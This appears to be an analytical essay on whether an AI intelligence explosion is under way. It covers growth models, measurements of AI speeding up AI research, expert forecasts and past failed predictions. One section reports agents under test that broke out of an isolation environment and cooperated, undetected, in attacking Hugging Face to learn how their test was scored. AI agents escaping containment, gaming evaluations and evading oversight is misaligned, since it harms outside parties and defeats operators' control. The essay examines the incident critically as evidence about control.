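dA/dt = cAʳ

In this formula, dA/dt is the increase in capability per year, c sets the overall speed, and r measures how strongly capability feeds back into further progress. If r is 1, capability grows by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth. If r is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as capability rises. If r is above 1, the rate keeps rising, and the formula reaches infinity on a definite date.

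Take A = 1 at the start, c = 0.1 and r = 1.5. Rearranging gives dA / A^1.5 = 0.1 dt, and integrating both sides gives

1/√A = 1 − 0.05t

The right-hand side falls to zero after 20 years, at which point A would have to be infinite. With the same c, other values of r give very different results:

| Years from the start | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
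| 15 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

When r is 1.5, capability doubles in 5.9 years, then in 4.1, then in 2.9. Chalmers's speed explosion, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last, corresponds to r = 2.

After five years, the fastest of the three curves is only 14% ahead of the slowest. AI benchmarks are hardly accurate enough to tell them apart, so enthusiasts and sceptics can each fit the early data with a curve that supports their view. Even if r is above 1, the singularity may be far off. With c = 0.1 and r = 1.1, the formula takes a hundred years to reach infinity.

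No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must eventually fail, and it may fail early. Thorstad, a philosopher who criticises the singularity hypothesis, gives the example of world population, which grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960, a model of this kind predicted an infinite population by 2026. Forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion. In AI, both c and r can change as researchers use up easy improvements or run short of computing power.

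### Chalmers against Thorstad

Chalmers bases his argument for an intelligence explosion on a proportionality thesis, which holds that more intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10% more capable than its designers, it can design one that is 10% more capable again. After 73 such generations, capability would have risen a thousandfold. Chalmers recognized that the gains could instead shrink with each generation. If a 10% gain led to a 5% gain, then 2.5% and so on, the total gain would never exceed about 21%.

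In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines can have general intelligence and may approach the human level, but he disputes the rapid growth that is supposed to follow. Bostrom's model has a machine twice as intelligent after 7.5 months and a thousand times as intelligent just before month 18, when the curve shoots up towards infinity. Thorstad thinks that anyone who expects this must provide a great deal of evidence, and that showing that it is physically possible is not enough. He points out that even exponential growth can be slow, since at 2% a year a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years.

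That objection weakens Bostrom's argument more than Chalmers's, because Chalmers allows decades for the last step. A capability that doubled every two years would grow a thousandfold in twenty years, even if r did not exceed 1. But Chalmers's argument does require the growth to last, and Thorstad's best evidence bears on whether it would.

Research has been compared to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, American drug companies got more than forty new drugs approved for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars they spent on research. By the 2000s, they got fewer than one. Computer chips kept doubling in capacity from 1971 to 2014, but only because the industry put more people and money into research as the productivity of that research fell eighteenfold.

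Chips improved exponentially for four decades despite falling returns to research, because companies kept adding researchers. AI is unusual because, if AI systems can do the research themselves, better AI supplies some of that extra effort. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) adds that progress can speed up in calendar time even while each improvement takes more work. Diminishing returns therefore make an intelligence explosion harder to achieve, but whether they prevent one depends on how much research effort AI adds and how quickly returns fall.

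Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to supply them. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers and computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition is

direct effect + (help from AI × gain from algorithms) > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. The "direct effect" is how much an improvement in algorithms speeds up the search for further improvements, and it is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors. "Help from AI" is how much a more capable model speeds up that search. "Gain from algorithms" is how much an improvement in algorithms raises a model's capability. The total plays the role of r.

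As an invented example, suppose the direct effect is 0.4, the help from AI is 0.5 and the gain from algorithms is 0.8. The total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, so progress slows unless companies keep adding people and computers. If help from AI doubled to 1, the total would be 1.2 and progress would accelerate by itself.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They calculate that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. They roughly estimate that each point has made it 9% more productive since coding agents appeared. That suggests no self-sustaining acceleration so far, although they think the figure has been rising and don't rule it out in the near future. The 9% depends on how much faster AI engineers report working, and people are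 poor judges of that, so the true figure may be lower. In the METR note, Cunningham and a co-author called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

Bottlenecks can stop the loop even after it has passed the threshold. Suppose that training a model involves two equally expensive processes, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times cheaper, the total cost falls by 45%. If AI makes it a thousand times cheaper, the total still falls by just under 50%, because the other process hasn't changed. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They list human judgement, experiments, computing power and data as possible bottlenecks. Even a more capable AI researcher would have to wait for experiments to finish, and they cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024.

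Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, liken an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, the harvest speeds up at first and then stalls. So Thorstad is right that rapid growth now doesn't prove rapid growth later. But he wrote before AI agents did much research, and his historical cases can't settle how difficult the research problems they eventually solve will be.

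### Looking for a singularity in the economy

A singularity might also appear in economic statistics. James Pethokoukis (2026), in *Are we just 18 months away from everything changing?*, defines a singularity as growth so fast that standard economics begins to break down. The Nobel laureate William Nordhaus had already devised tests for something similar. His *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015) argues that the answer depends mainly on how easily computing can replace other inputs, such as labour.

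Economists measure how readily companies replace labour with computing by the elasticity of substitution, which Nordhaus sets at 1.25 in one simulation. If computing becomes half as expensive relative to labour, companies use 2^1.25, or about 2.4, times as much of it per worker, and their spending on it rises by 19% relative to their spending on labour. With an elasticity of 0.8, they would use only 1.7 times as much, and computing's share of spending would shrink. In Nordhaus's simulation, capital improves by 10% a year and takes a growing share of income, so economic growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays constant.

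The model predicts six trends that should be visible as a singularity approaches. For example, productivity growth should increase and capital's share of income should rise towards 100%. But productivity growth was slowing, and Robin Hanson's blog post *Failed Singularity Model* reports that four of the six trends went the wrong way. A forum post, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, says Nordhaus concluded that there would be no singularity before 2100.

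Nordhaus wrote the paper in 2015 and published it in a journal in 2021, before AI agents did any significant research. His tests would also detect a singularity late. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could rapidly get better at improving algorithms without getting much better at most other work, in which case the loop could run for some time inside a few companies before it showed up in national accounts. A sustained upturn in several of Nordhaus's trends would be strong evidence of an economic singularity. The lack of such an upturn so far is good evidence against the claim that a singularity has already transformed the economy, but weak evidence about what is happening in the laboratories.

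### How long a task AI can finish

METR's time horizon is probably the most widely quoted measure of AI progress. METR estimates how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, many of them in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gave horizons of 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in 2023), 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025) and about 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

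For that edition, METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. The post *METR Time Horizons* calculates that horizons are now growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year means doubling roughly every three and a half months.

The newsletter Natural20 said that Opus 4.5 could "reliably complete" tasks that took experts more than five hours, but a model that fails half the time is not reliable. The newsletter then described the 14.5-hour horizon of the next model, Opus 4.6, as nearly two days of expert labour "replaced in a single AI session". But 14.5 hours is how long people would need for the task, and the tasks in the test have clear instructions and results that someone can check, unlike much expert work. The estimate was also very uncertain, with an upper limit of 98 hours. METR corrected its method in March, which lowered the figures for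 recent models by up to 20%.

By May, METR had estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with METR's current tasks. Scores at that limit can't show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

A constant doubling time means exponential growth, however short it is. Doubling times that kept getting shorter without a matching rise in spending would suggest a runaway process. The doubling time has shortened since 2024, but the rapid scale-up of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, could also explain this. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow again once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets, because companies can scale up a new method very quickly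 only while they are spending little on it.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Companies have published several measures of how much of their research AI does. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, says that Claude wrote 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude, under human supervision, "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Both figures are self-reported, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind the 26%. Because the figures measure AI's share of the work, they can't establish how much faster the work goes. A company could raise that share by letting AI write ten times as much code, but progress would barely change if most of the code added little.

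OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do, under human direction, well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its more detailed November update, *Research acceleration*, reports that between March and October the share of tasks that agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight. In October, agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring a model's training, but at only 25% of jobs writing code to run finished models.

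These too are OpenAI's own estimates. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the agents improved. It also reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with most of the key ideas behind its latest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though one researcher said an agent had suggested important ideas.

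The same article gives figures for both effort and results. The typical researcher's agents went from doing half of an eight-hour day's work each day to doing 5.7 eight-hour days' work. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, its models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for the field since late 2024. So agents worked about eleven times as many hours, while progress was about 17% faster. The comparison is rough because the two periods overlap, OpenAI modified the index, and research done in October may not show up in a model until months later. Still, it suggests that the amount of time agents work is a poor measure of the speed of progress.

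The strongest evidence for acceleration comes from outside Anthropic, although it relies on Anthropic's data. METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they estimate that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI and is confident that a faster build-up of computing power did not cause it.

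The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's caveats that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR guesses that about 80% of the acceleration is due to AI but calls that number very uncertain.

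In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a far higher figure, saying that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and had already criticised an earlier staff survey in its May 2026 review of another Anthropic report. But the two figures can both be true. If AI made half of the company's work twelve times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the work overall would go only 1.8 times as fast.

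Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that publishing it would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes the missing evidence and describes METR's report as commissioned by Anthropic. The missing evidence is a more serious problem than the report's origin, and "commissioned" may give the wrong impression, because METR took free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

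Even if the 1.9 is right, it doesn't establish a runaway loop. In the growth equation, a useful new tool can double c once and leave r unchanged, so progress moves to a faster pace and stays there. In a runaway loop, the speed-up would keep growing. METR thinks AI's contribution has grown over time, and it saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months, though it has little confidence in that finding. Cunningham and colleagues' definition requires acceleration without growth in other inputs, and nobody has observed that, because the computing power available to Anthropic also kept growing throughout.

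In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. He admits that the estimates could be wrong and bottlenecks could appear, and the extrapolation depends on one year of acceleration continuing. But his complaint about the sceptics is fair. The well-known forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In September, people relying only on public models could reasonably say that the trend had barely changed, but METR's data on unreleased models made that position harder to defend.

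### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an environment meant to isolate them and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* describes hundreds of agents working together, undetected, to get better test scores. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It thought they had mainly been trying to find out how the test scored them.

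Critics blame the people in charge. Marcus writes that a human launched the exercise and that OpenAI's ordinary safeguards would have prevented the attack if they had been on. Crowcroft thinks OpenAI failed to isolate the agents properly, a precaution that other organisations take routinely. Riemer and Peter call the incident a failure of security governance and object to accounts that make it "sound like an awakening".

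The break-in is very poor evidence for an intelligence explosion. No agent designed a better AI system, and nobody measured any change in the speed of research. An attack like this requires only capable agents, a badly chosen goal and weak barriers, so it is about as likely whether or not an explosion has begun (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

The attack is much better evidence about control. The agents pursued their goal in a harmful way that nobody had asked for, and large numbers of them cooperated on it before anyone stopped them. Better barriers might well have prevented the damage, but they wouldn't have changed what the agents were trying to do. Marcus's remark that it was only "a drill" understates the attack, which hit a real company.

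### Tests to agree on beforehand

People can settle whether a singularity is under way only if they agree in advance on what would count as evidence. *From Grind to Grasp* offers a workable criterion for recursive self-improvement. An AI system must help build a successor that is better than it is at improving AI, so that the next improvement of similar size takes less effort or the same resources produce a larger one. These gains must then continue from one system to the next.

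Suppose a company keeps its staff and computing power constant. With the help of one generation of AI, it gains ten points on a fixed index in twelve months. With the next generation it gains ten more in nine months, and with the one after that, another ten in less than seven. That would be good evidence of a feedback loop. If the times were twelve, nine and nine months, AI would have sped up research only once. Companies won't freeze their budgets to run this test, but outsiders could correct for growth in staff and computing power if companies published the figures that Cunningham and colleagues ask for, such as computing power used in training, spending on AI labour and the share of technical advances that AI produced.

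A company could also randomly assign research teams either the newest model or one from a year earlier. If the newest model makes no difference to what the teams achieve, the loop is weak at that point, whatever staff say in surveys.

| Question | What would count as a yes | Evidence by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does each generation speed up the next? | Three generations in a row, after correcting for staff and computing power | One estimated speed-up at Anthropic, while computing power grew |
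| Does AI direct the research? | AI supplies most of the key ideas and judges the results | OpenAI's researchers credit people with most key ideas |
| Do other companies see the same? | Outside measurements agree across several developers | About 1.9 at Anthropic, 1.4 across all developers |
| Has it reached the economy? | Several years of rising productivity growth and a rising capital share | Four of Nordhaus's six trends went the wrong way in his data |
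| Have people lost control? | Operators can't stop a system that has its normal safeguards on | A serious break-in by agents without those safeguards |

The first two questions test Good's mechanism, and the last tests the loss of control that completes the definition of a singularity. On the second question, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) usefully adds that anyone who calls the process autonomous should specify how much people are still involved, and where. To test whether prediction is failing, forecasters could publish expected ranges for the next AI models' scores. Results that repeatedly fell far outside those ranges would give some support to Vinge's claim that the old models of the future have stopped working.

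AI companies already grade their own systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to reach its "High" level for AI self-improvement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

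These grades concern what a particular model can do and which precautions it needs. A reader can't use them to score an executive's statement that the singularity has arrived, the way astronomers can score a reported signal on the revised Rio scale. In that scale's terms, METR's finding at Anthropic would be an "unverified signal", because a second group has analysed the data but all of it comes from one source.

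## How forecast dates are made and how they have turned out

Most public claims about a singularity name a future year. Nobody can check that year against today's evidence, but a reader can ask how the forecaster arrived at it and how earlier forecasts made in the same way turned out. Forecasters usually survey experts, pool the predictions of people who compete to be accurate, or extend a trend. Nearly all the resulting dates are for machines that can do what people do, rather than for a singularity. The arrival of such machines is only the first of Chalmers's premises.

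### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts runs the best-known survey, in which it questions people who have published at leading AI conferences. Katja Grace, who leads the group, writes in its *FAQ* that she has run the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The questions hardly change, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so new wording can't explain most changes in the answers.

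One question asks about "high-level machine intelligence". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 round, says this exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another question asks when machines will be able to take over every occupation. These are the dates at which the combined forecast reaches 50%:

| Survey | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every occupation |
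|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The newest figures come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. AI Impacts collected the underlying answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, so they predate almost all the systems that executives now cite as evidence of a singularity. For the 2022 survey, the article gives 2059 rather than 2060.

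An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The forecast dates for the two ought to be close together, but they were 69 years apart in 2023 and 56 years apart in 2024. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, explains the gap by saying that full automation also requires companies to deploy the machines. But the survey tells respondents to consider what is feasible and ignore adoption, so that can't be the whole explanation. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that respondents may imagine people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, or may not be thinking carefully. The order of the questions may also matter. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents name one that they expect to be among the last to be automated, which draws their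 attention to the hardest case. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large.

A journalist can cite the same survey to write "AI researchers expect machines to match people by 2042" or "AI researchers expect human jobs to last until 2098."

The way AI Impacts asks for a date also affects the forecast. It asks some respondents for the years by which the chance of an event reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. It asks others for the chance that the event will happen within a fixed number of years, and their forecasts are consistently later. In an invented example, a researcher might name 2045 as the year of a 50% chance, but say "30%" when asked for the chance by 2045. Those answers contradict, and nobody knows which is closer to what the researcher believes. AI Impacts combines both kinds of answer in its published date.

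AI Impacts combines the researchers' answers by fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves. Suppose a third of researchers put the chance that the event happens by 2042 at 95%, a third at 50% and a third at 5%. The average is 50%, so the group's forecast date is 2042, although two-thirds of the group gave chances far from 50%. Other methods are possible, and Tom Adamczewski wrote a report for AI Impacts on the choice of method (2024).

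Who replies can also skew a survey's results. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted in 2016 replied, about 21%. In 2024 AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its names. In an earlier survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts, while 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). People who go to such a conference are more likely than most to think that AGI is achievable, so the sample leaned toward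 that view.

A group's forecast date can move because different people reply, even if nobody changes their mind. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a late 2019 survey of some of the people who had answered in 2016. Their combined date moved fourteen years later, from 2062 to 2076, although the sample was small and the change was not statistically significant. This makes the thirteen-year move to an earlier date between 2022 and 2023 harder to interpret on its own. But the 2024 date is earlier still, and AI had improved a great deal in the meantime, so a real change of opinion is the more likely explanation.

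Respondents to the 2024 survey also estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year before, and the average was 18%. The general version of this question has no deadline, so it is wrong to combine it with the 2042 date and report that researchers see a 10% chance of extinction by 2042.

### Tournaments, panels and prediction platforms

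AI researchers are not necessarily good at forecasting AI progress because, as 80,000 Hours points out, a specialist in one type of algorithm may not be good at judging trends across the whole field. Forecasting tournaments therefore include superforecasters, people with outstanding records on earlier questions, most of which were about events a few months or years away.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the institute, describes four stages of discussion, designed to reward persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. The institute now also runs monthly surveys of a standing panel of computer scientists, economists and other experts, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).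 Metaculus, a public website, lets anyone enter a forecast and combines the entries.

These methods work best when a clear result arrives soon. Forecasters can build a record on next year's benchmark scores, but nobody has a record on events in 2050. To score a forecast of AGI, the organisers also need a resolution criterion, a test agreed in advance that settles whether AGI has arrived. The 2022 tournament's unusual criterion was whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The institute's panel instead forecasts whether more than half of its own members will agree that AGI exists. Both questions can be settled, but forecasters must partly predict other people's opinions to answer them.

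Such answers are easy to misreport. The panel's organisers described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of panellists would pick each description as the closest match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first presented this as the probability of rapid progress, then restored the original wording after critics objected. The two measures differ because an expert could be certain that progress will be slow and still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid.

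The choice of forecasters matters as much as it does in a survey. In January 2023 Samotsvety (2023), a small team of successful forecasters, gave AGI about a 28% chance of arriving by 2030. They defined AGI as a system that could pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it apart from a person, even when that person is in the top 5% of humans and can consult experts. That looks no easier than persuading Bostrom, yet their figure is about 28 times the tournament superforecasters' 1%. Both the questions and the forecasters differed. Samotsvety's members had chosen to spend a lot of time on AI, and either what they learned or the interest that drew them to the subject could explain their earlier date.

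### Extending a trend

The research group Epoch built a model that estimates how much computing power it would take to train a "transformative" AI, roughly one that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The model then extends trends in hardware, spending and algorithmic efficiency to estimate when somebody could afford that much. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that Epoch's default inputs give a 70% chance of such an AI by 2050 and a median date of 2036. Epoch's staff did not present this as their overall view, because the inputs only continue past trends.

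These models are very sensitive to their assumptions. Suppose, as a simplified and invented example, that a transformative system needs 1,000 times today's effective computing power and that the supply grows fourfold a year. The system would arrive in five years. If it needed a million times today's computing power, it would take ten years, and if growth also slowed to twofold a year, it would take twenty. Nobody knows the requirement to within a factor of 1,000 or can promise that investment will keep growing, so forecasters can use the same method to justify almost any date in the next few decades.

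Extrapolating a trend is safer over a short period and for a task that someone has measured. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on text-based job tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in spring 2024 to above 70% by autumn 2025. They calculate that if recent trends persist, AI will complete most such tasks with 88% to 97% success by 2030.

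That forecast is conditional and covers text tasks done to a "minimally sufficient" standard. It is weak evidence about whole jobs. If a project has twenty steps and AI has a 95% chance of succeeding at each, independently of the others, it completes all twenty only 36% of the time. The headline "AI will do 97% of office work by 2030" would leave out the condition, the standard and the difference between a task and a job.

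### Why current dates run from 2028 to 2098

| Forecast | What has to happen | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: one system passes a set of tests, including a short Turing test and a school mathematics exam | 2028 |
| Cybernews poll, October 2026 | AI matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks | about 2029–2031 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "General" AI: a harder set, including a long Turing test and assembling a model car | 2032 |
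| Scott Alexander | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Superforecasters on the institute's panel, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists, given that they do so before 2100 | 2047 |
| Experts on the same panel | The same | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | 2098 |

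The earliest and latest dates in the table are forecasts of different things. The biggest gap between neighbouring rows arises mostly because researchers from the same population were asked differently worded questions. Changing the question moved the AI Impacts date by 56 years. Without the table's last row, the forecasts span only 22 years.

The panel's 2050 date also assumes that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gives this an 80% chance. If it happens, the expert gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these probabilities by 0.8 removes the condition and gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the unconditional median around 2057. This conversion is rough, since the 80% and the dates are separate medians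 and may come from different people, but "experts expect AGI by 2050" makes the forecast sound about seven years earlier than it is.

Differences in definition explain only part of the disagreement. The panel's AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The harder Metaculus question requires a robot to build a model car, while the panel's definition requires no physical ability. That should make the Metaculus date later, but it is eighteen years earlier. In other respects the Metaculus question is easier, because it sets no cost limit and doesn't test every profession. The people who choose to forecast AI on a public website probably also expect faster progress than the average panellist.

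Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, separately forecasts when AI could do most knowledge work and when it will actually do it, two dates that other forecasters often merge. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 25% chance that AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then gives a 50% chance that AI will actually do half of those jobs less than ten years after that. The delay comes from companies having to buy the systems, fit them to particular uses and satisfy regulators. The second date, several years after the first, is the relevant one for predicting when office work will change.

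Some of the same group's dates have moved both later and earlier. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* follows individual forecasters, so a change in who is forecasting isn't mistaken for a change of opinion. It finds that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic of the AI Futures Project all moved their dates later during 2025, and that Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved theirs earlier in 2026. Forecasters should change their dates when the evidence changes, but a newspaper that reports only the moves to earlier dates will give its readers the impression that forecasts only ever get earlier.

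The Cybernews poll is the weakest evidence in the table. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the poll surveyed 103 researchers online. Of these, 22% said that AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. Yet 52% of all respondents said that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, whose timing nobody can predict.

### Dates that came too early

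In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. The same year, I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century. Neither forecast came true. Good's was less certain, and even an event with a 60% chance fails to happen four times in ten, but both men expected far too much too soon.

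An event can still happen after its forecast date has passed. In the late 1950s Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, almost thirty years late. Concluding in 1970 that computers would never play chess that well would have been a worse mistake than Simon and Newell's.

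In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to the 1950s. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. That range is convenient for forecasters because it is soon enough to interest the public, but they may have moved on by the time the date arrives. Armstrong and Sotala also found that experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts and to predictions that had already failed.

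The AI Impacts date was 45 years away in 2016, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. The 2024 figure is inside the suspicious range, but if researchers were merely repeating "about twenty years", the date would have been about twenty years away each time. The researchers may still be wrong, but they aren't making the mistake that Armstrong and Sotala found.

Not all early AI researchers were as confident as Simon. In a 2016 review for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser found that hype had peaked between 1956 and about 1973, but that later accounts exaggerate how widely researchers shared it. A 1972 poll supports him. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Donald Michie questioned people attending lectures at University College London, and most thought that human-level machines were at least fifty years away. Their forecast, which meant 2022 or later, was much more accurate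 than Simon's. Few people quote it, because cautious forecasts make less interesting stories.

Vinge's forecast is still open. In 1993 he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He took a risk that most forecasters avoid by giving both an earliest and a latest date, and he was right about the earliest. But he gave no probability for the range, so a miss would show only that something he considered unlikely had happened.

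Kurzweil graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and judged 86% of them correct. When Armstrong asked volunteers to assess the 2009 predictions from Kurzweil's 1999 book, they rated close to half true or mostly true. The share fell to about a quarter for the book's 2019 predictions. Graders differ so much partly because many of the predictions didn't specify what would count as correct. A prediction that people will "commonly" use some device, for example, could be marked correct if a few enthusiasts use it, or only if most of the population does. Kurzweil's two most famous dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity, can't be tested yet, but the decline from half to a quarter is a reason to trust his longer-range forecasts less.

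### Early dates for aliens

The astronomer Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute forecast in 2004 that a search would probably detect a signal within about two decades. Like Epoch's model, his forecast extended a trend. He took estimates of 10,000 to a million transmitting civilisations in the galaxy, which mean one transmitter for every 10 million to 100,000 stars in a galaxy of 100 billion. He then worked out how many stars astronomers would have to examine and how soon faster computers and a new set of telescopes would let them do it.

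About two decades later, nobody has confirmed a signal. One assumption failed because the Allen Telescope Array got 42 dishes instead of the planned 350. The number of transmitters was a guess, and published guesses differ by a factor of hundreds of billions. In 2012 Shostak told an audience that he would buy everyone a cup of coffee if there was no detection within two dozen years, which moved the date to about 2036. Astronomers searched less than he had assumed they would, so missing the first date is only weak evidence against aliens, but it is a stronger reason to distrust the new date.

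In April 2015 Ellen Stofan, then NASA's chief scientist, said she expected strong indications of life beyond Earth within a decade and definitive evidence within twenty to thirty years. She specified that she meant microbes, though a headline could easily leave that out. Her decade ended in April 2025, the month in which Madhusudhan and colleagues published their claim about gases on K2-18b. In September 2025 NASA announced a potential biosignature in a Martian rock. Neither finding has convinced most scientists, but because she never defined "strong indications", people can still disagree about whether her forecast was correct. Her deadline for definitive evidence falls between 2035 and 2045. Finding microbes by then would fulfill that forecast but would not be first contact.

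### Dates that came too late

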